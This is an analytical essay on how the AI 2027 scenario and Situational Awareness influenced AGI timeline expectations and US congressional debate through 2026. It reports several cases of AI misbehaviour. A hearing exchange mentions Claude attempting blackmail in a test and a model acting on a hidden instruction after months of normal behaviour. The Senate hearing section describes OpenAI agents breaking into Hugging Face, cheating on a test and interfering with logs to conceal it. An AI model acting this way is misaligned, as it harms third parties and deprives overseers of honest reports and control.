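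Belsunces Gonçalves also uses the term "sociotechnical fictions" for imagined futures that people don't recognise as fiction because they come with the authority of science. *AI 2027* calls itself a scenario, but some of the coverage obscured this. The Independent called it a "study", and Inc reported its plot as an announcement.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise planners to treat AGI forecasts as aids for building scenarios, not as "point estimates to optimize around". They note that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. On this approach, a story set in 2027 can be worth planning for whether its authors' median is 2028 or 2035, and a two-year change in the median is little reason to stop.

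Their report, which they drafted mainly with language models and then checked and revised, also contains a date that readers could easily misunderstand. Its summary gives 2047 as the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task, from the most recent large survey of experts. It cites a paper published in October 2025, but a footnote dates the survey to 2023, before either the essay or the scenario existed.

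### Did these works change what people expect?

No study has isolated the effect of *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027* on public expectations. The known evidence of their reach is mostly about influential individuals, such as US vice president JD Vance, who reportedly read *AI 2027*. It doesn't show how many readers came to expect AGI in 2027, or how many of those got the year from a headline.

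The effect may not have been large, at least among experts. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047, compared with about 2060 in the previous survey, in 2022. AI researchers had therefore already moved their expectations earlier by the time Aschenbrenner published. Measuring what the two works added would require separating their influence from that of the AI models released in the same months. One way would be to show the scenario to some randomly chosen people and not to others, then ask both groups when they expect AGI.

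## What have officials and legislators done with the date?

In Washington, 2027 has come up mainly in witness testimony. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, but didn't mention the year. Members of Congress who called for urgent action usually pointed to China, a security incident or warnings from people inside the AI companies. Congress's 2025 decision to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws is the one most likely to have depended on the date, but even that seems to have had other causes.

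### A vice president who had read the scenario

Vance made his remark to Ross Douthat in an interview at the American embassy in Rome. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," he said, adding that he hadn't listened to the podcast. Neither man named the paper in the exchange, which Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter issue *AI #117*. It was almost certainly the scenario, because Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo on the same programme that month.

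Vance had not adopted the scenario's timetable. He said that people could wake up "very soon" in a world without cybersecurity, where no bank account was safe. But he expected "a relatively slow pace of change" in jobs, which is hard to reconcile with a scenario in which AI can do the work of software engineers by early 2027.

Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered, "I don't know," and asked in return, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" If it didn't, he feared, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He hoped Pope Leo would offer the moral leadership that he thought the American government was not equipped to provide.

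Some people who wanted a pause thought the scenario had failed, because Vance, its most powerful reader, had come away thinking about an arms race. Others replied that American officials already treated every new technology as a contest with China, so it was an achievement that he hadn't dismissed a pause at once. Mowshowitz leaned towards the second view and thought Vance might accept a pause if China joined it.

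The second reading fits the scenario better. The scenario's two endings split at a vote on whether to slow down while China is only a few months behind, and Vance was worrying about the same choice. But he could have heard the argument about China from almost anyone in Washington, so his answer is weak evidence of how much the scenario influenced him.

His objection also applies whatever the year. How long the United States can safely pause alone depends mostly on the size of its lead. According to one scorecard of Aschenbrenner's predictions, the best Chinese open models were three to six months behind in 2026. With a lead of that size, a one-year pause would be just as risky in 2035 as in 2027. An early date does matter for negotiations, because it leaves less time to reach an agreement under which both countries stop.

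Ivanka Trump also read *Situational Awareness*, according to Mowshowitz. She had advised her father during his first term but held no office when the essay came out, so her interest is evidence of the essay's reach but not of official use.

### The dates that witnesses gave Congress

In spring 2025, the former OpenAI board member who testified for CSET told a House Judiciary subcommittee that the heads of the leading companies expected AGI within two to five years, or between 2027 and 2030. She said leading researchers inside and outside the companies shared this view. She cited Amodei's "2026-2027" in a footnote, along with later dates from Altman and Hassabis.

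Her argument didn't depend on the early date, and she didn't ask the subcommittee to accept the companies' forecasts. "Even if their projected timelines are overly optimistic," she wrote, AI at this level would transform the economy, politics and international relations. She concluded that the government should help protect the companies' trade secrets and learn what they were building. Both aims would be reasonable even if AGI were ten years away, though the forecasts gave the subcommittee a reason to start soon.

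Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, relied on the date more directly in June 2025, when he told the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". Mowshowitz quotes him in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, an account of the hearing.

Clark took the cautious "could" from Anthropic's March submission to the White House and the narrower dates from the company's blog post, which had said "we expect". The word "buildable" weakened the claim further, since a company may be able to build something it has not yet built.

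A witness's statement that the technology could be buildable is very hard to check. An author at Redwood Research proposed a test for Anthropic's forecast, which is worded "we expect". He would count it as clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't do any of several things, such as automating the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The same result wouldn't disprove the witness's statement, because the technology could be buildable even if no one had built it.

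The early date had little effect on the rest of Clark's testimony. When Representative Shontel Brown asked about workers whom automation might leave behind, he recommended spreading the technology and adjusting regulation. Mowshowitz complained that Clark answered as if Amodei had not predicted that AI would automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Representative Jill Tokuda asked about the industry's responsibilities, and Clark, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, suggested returning to the broader effects in three or four years. That would be more than a year after the latest date in his opening statement.

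Kokotajlo testified on September 30, 2026, before a Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management. In his spoken statement, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he mentioned neither the scenario nor the year 2027. He said that the automation of AI research "could happen any year now" and put the chance at about 50 percent by the end of 2028. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told the same senators that companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

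| Witness | Testified in | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former OpenAI board member | spring 2025 | AGI | within 2 to 5 years, according to the heads of the companies |
| Clark | June 2025 | "Powerful AI" | could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Hobbhahn | September 2026 | Fully automated AI researchers | could come within two years |
| Kokotajlo | September 2026 | Automated AI research | about 50 percent by the end of 2028 |

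Clark and Kokotajlo were answering different questions, so a legislator who compared these dates might wrongly think that the forecast had slipped by a year or two. Clark was saying what might be possible, while Kokotajlo was giving a median, and one person's answers to those two questions can easily be years apart. They also had different events in mind, since powerful AI, as Anthropic defines it, is somewhat more capable than an automated researcher.

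Kokotajlo's figure matched his published forecast from August, which gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Six weeks after the hearing, he and his co-authors moved the likely date to 2027, so his spoken testimony gives a later date than the one he now defends.

### A hearing on China that turned to superintelligence

The House hearing where Clark spoke was titled "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", and most of it was about beating China. Mark Beall, another witness, tried to separate the commercial and military race between the United States and China from the race to superintelligence, which he described as a contest between humanity and time. He argued that nobody could win the second race and that countries could only hope to survive it. He wanted America to compete hard in the first while staying open to narrow talks with China about the second.

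Beall warned of an existential crisis, but his prepared statement gave no year. The members who responded most strongly also gave no year in the remarks quoted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Tokuda called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Representative Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had frightened many of his colleagues, and said, "Anybody who doesn't feel urgency around this issue is not paying attention."

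Some officials and legislators made arguments similar to those in *AI 2027* without mentioning it. Representative Nathaniel Moran said that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, which drives the scenario's plot, and asked about the strategic surprises this could cause. But companies had said publicly that they planned to automate research, so his question doesn't show that he had read the scenario.

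Other members were reacting to experiments. Representative Neal Dunn asked about a test in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, and about research showing that a model could behave normally for months before acting on a hidden instruction. Clark said that safety testing might reduce such risks, but Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt a lot better.

Belief in superintelligence led the members to very different policies. Representative Seth Moulton wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi was preparing an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to share human values and obey the laws that apply to people. Representative Ritchie Torres, by contrast, said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone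 else. He then asked Clark about comparing the effort to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Clark agreed that America should do the work at home, but pointed out that private companies were doing it.

An early date makes each of these policies more urgent but does not show which is better. Torres could use it to argue for building faster, and Moulton to argue for negotiating sooner. To choose between them, a legislator has to judge whether the companies can control what they build and whether China would keep an agreement. Krishnamoorthi's bill does not depend on the date, because its requirements would apply whenever AGI arrived. Mowshowitz supported the bill's aim but pointed out a technical difficulty, which is that nobody knows how to make sure an AGI has human values.

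### The ten-year ban on state laws

One exchange at the hearing did connect the date to a specific measure. Congress was considering a budget bill that would stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and Representative Darin LaHood asked Clark about it. Clark wanted a single federal framework, but he warned that powerful AI was coming soon and that Congress would leave a regulatory vacuum if it blocked the states without passing its own rules.

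This was a strong argument if his date was even roughly right. A ten-year ban that began in 2025 would have lasted until 2035. When *AI 2027* appeared that April, its authors' median forecasts for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035, so even the most cautious of them gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving before states could act again. Supporters of the ban could accept those dates if they expected Congress to pass federal rules in the meantime, but otherwise they were betting that states wouldn't need their own rules for a decade.

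Congress soon removed the ban from the bill, but the date was probably not the reason. According to Transformer's coverage in the week of the hearing, Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed the ban in a newspaper article, and Republican senators including Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul reportedly asked their leader to remove it. Industry groups lobbied for the ban, one of them with a seven-figure advertising campaign.

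Much of the bargaining was over the federal broadband funds that states would lose if they broke the ban. Senators were arguing over whether the penalty should apply to all $42.5 billion or only to $500 million of new funding. With the smaller penalty, Transformer suggested, California and New York might decide that regulating AI was worth the cost. None of this depended on when AGI would arrive. Some senators may have had Clark's warning in mind, but nothing in the account shows it, and a Republican could vote against the ban just to defend states' rights.

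### When officials expect slow change

In his interview with Douthat, Vance used his expectation of slow change to argue for doing less about jobs. In the 1970s, people predicted that cash machines would put hundreds of thousands of bank tellers out of work, but he said there are more tellers now than before, doing somewhat different and more productive work. He expected something similar for truck drivers, who would sleep more and earn more while the truck drove itself on the highway. He was much more worried about teenagers forming attachments to chatbots.

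Mowshowitz called this a "zombie argument". He accepted that displaced workers can move to new jobs up to a point. Bank tellers could because the cash machine performed only one of their tasks. But if AI can also learn the job a displaced worker moves into, the worker may have no other job to move to. The two men disagree about more than the pace of change, but the pace matters because workers and schools can adapt much more easily to a change that takes thirty years than to one that takes three.

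Vance was applying a general view of technology, not responding to news that AGI had been delayed. Such news came later that year. By the time Krishnan criticised the scenario's title from the White House in November 2025, Kokotajlo agreed that events were moving somewhat slower than the scenario had described.

A delay of that size is a poor argument against regulation, because laws also take time. Suppose Congress had started work in January 2026, when the press was reporting that doomsday had been postponed. If Congress needed a year to pass a law and regulators needed two more to implement it, the law would have taken effect in January 2029. Kokotajlo's revised median for AGI, the date by which he thought it as likely as not, was December 2030. Regulators would have had less than two years of experience with the law by then.

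The argument is stronger for someone who expects AGI much later. An official who agreed with the experts whose median was 2050 could reasonably worry that rules written in 2026 would fit later systems badly. But that forecast is different from the *AI 2027* authors' forecast, and the official couldn't cite their move from 2028 to 2030 to support it.

### Warnings from insiders and a break-in

Alarm in Congress rose sharply in September 2026, two months before the authors returned to 2027. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) traced the alarm to Anthropic insiders who had warned that week that AI could end humanity. One House Democrat told him that Congress should "act with urgency". Some of the demands for action were prompted by the resignation of the researcher Jacob Coxon, who accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards superintelligence without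 properly addressing the risks. International Business Times' headline, *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026), gave a date three years after 2027.

Despite the alarm, Congress still had no consensus a few days later, and President Trump still opposed regulation, Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar then proposed to ban superintelligence, and progressives were also considering a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

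The Senate hearing on September 30 was mainly about a break-in that had already taken place, in July, when AI agents from OpenAI got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chris Painter, the president of METR, explained that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, in part by interfering with logs.

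The break-in impressed senators more than a forecast would because it had a victim and a company to question, and nobody had to accept a disputed model to believe it had happened. Senator Andy Kim worried that many other incidents never become public. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems cause.

Liability of this kind is useful no matter when AGI arrives. It would have helped Hugging Face in 2026 and would help the victim of a similar break-in twenty years later. But courts award damages after the harm, so liability protects people only if companies survive to pay and the prospect of paying makes them careful. Someone who expects an AI that could permanently escape human control would want measures that work before anything goes wrong.

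Kokotajlo recommended two such measures. He asked for much more transparency, complaining that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had allowed it six days on the premises. He also wanted the companies to move computing power away from AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for this research, and suggested 10 percent as an example of a lower share.

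A rough calculation shows what the second measure would achieve. Going from 50 to 10 percent leaves a company with a fifth of its former computing power for research. Assume, for illustration, that the company's total computing power triples every year. The amount left for research then gets back to its old level after about a year and a half:

log(5) ÷ log(3) ≈ 1.5 years

Research would then stay about a year and a half behind where it would otherwise be, as long as the limit held. That delay is a large gain for someone who expects automated research in 2027 or 2028 and wants time to make it safe, but for someone who expects it in 2050, the limit would be a heavy burden for a small change. Kokotajlo's proposal, unlike liability, is therefore worth much more if his dates are right.

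The senators' main objection was the one Vance had raised sixteen months earlier. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Senator Joni Ernst, who wanted to keep developing AI while strengthening safeguards. Senator Gary Peters saw a dilemma for himself and his colleagues, because limits that China didn't share could leave America behind. Over those sixteen months, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, then part of the way back. The objection had not changed, which suggests that it never depended much on the date.

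Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which restricts the internet and social media so severely, would let uncontrolled AI agents loose in its own economy. His point is a good reply to the claim that China would never limit AI, but a weaker reply to Ernst, because Beijing could keep its public chatbots under tight control while its companies automated research as fast as they could.

Former AI researchers warned a New York City Council hearing in October that humanity might lose control of AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a number on the worst-case risk, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026).

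### Since the authors returned to 2027

On December 2, 2026, three weeks after the authors' update, Sanders declared in the Senate that AI was a national emergency. The declaration had no legal force, because only the president can declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) described the speech as part of a political strategy centred on human survival.

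He justified this by citing the pace of AI, which he said people had once thought unimaginable, and the fears of leading experts. In the passages that Giella (2026) quotes in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, he gave no date for superintelligence and allowed that the experts might be wrong, saying, "I would rather be safe than sorry." This argument requires only that listeners think the chance of disaster is too high, not that they accept 2027 or any median forecast, so it also protects him if 2027 passes uneventfully.

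Sanders also cited the November elections, in which voters had approved 46 of 47 measures restricting the construction of data centres. He called this "an unmistakable message". In a Politico poll, about two in three Americans said there was at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

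These results probably explain the new interest in Congress better than a forecast does. Sanders linked the two when he told CNN that AI had become a major issue in the campaign and that his colleagues were "beginning to wake up". He had proposed his ban in September, when Kokotajlo's published median for automated AI research was still the end of 2028. The return to 2027 may have strengthened his case in December, but it can't have prompted the proposal.

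The year nonetheless matters in Washington for a practical reason, because the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, will then have a Senate majority behind him. If *AI 2027* is right about when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, this Congress will have less than twelve months to pass a law before then, and the president, who still opposed regulation in September, would have to sign it.
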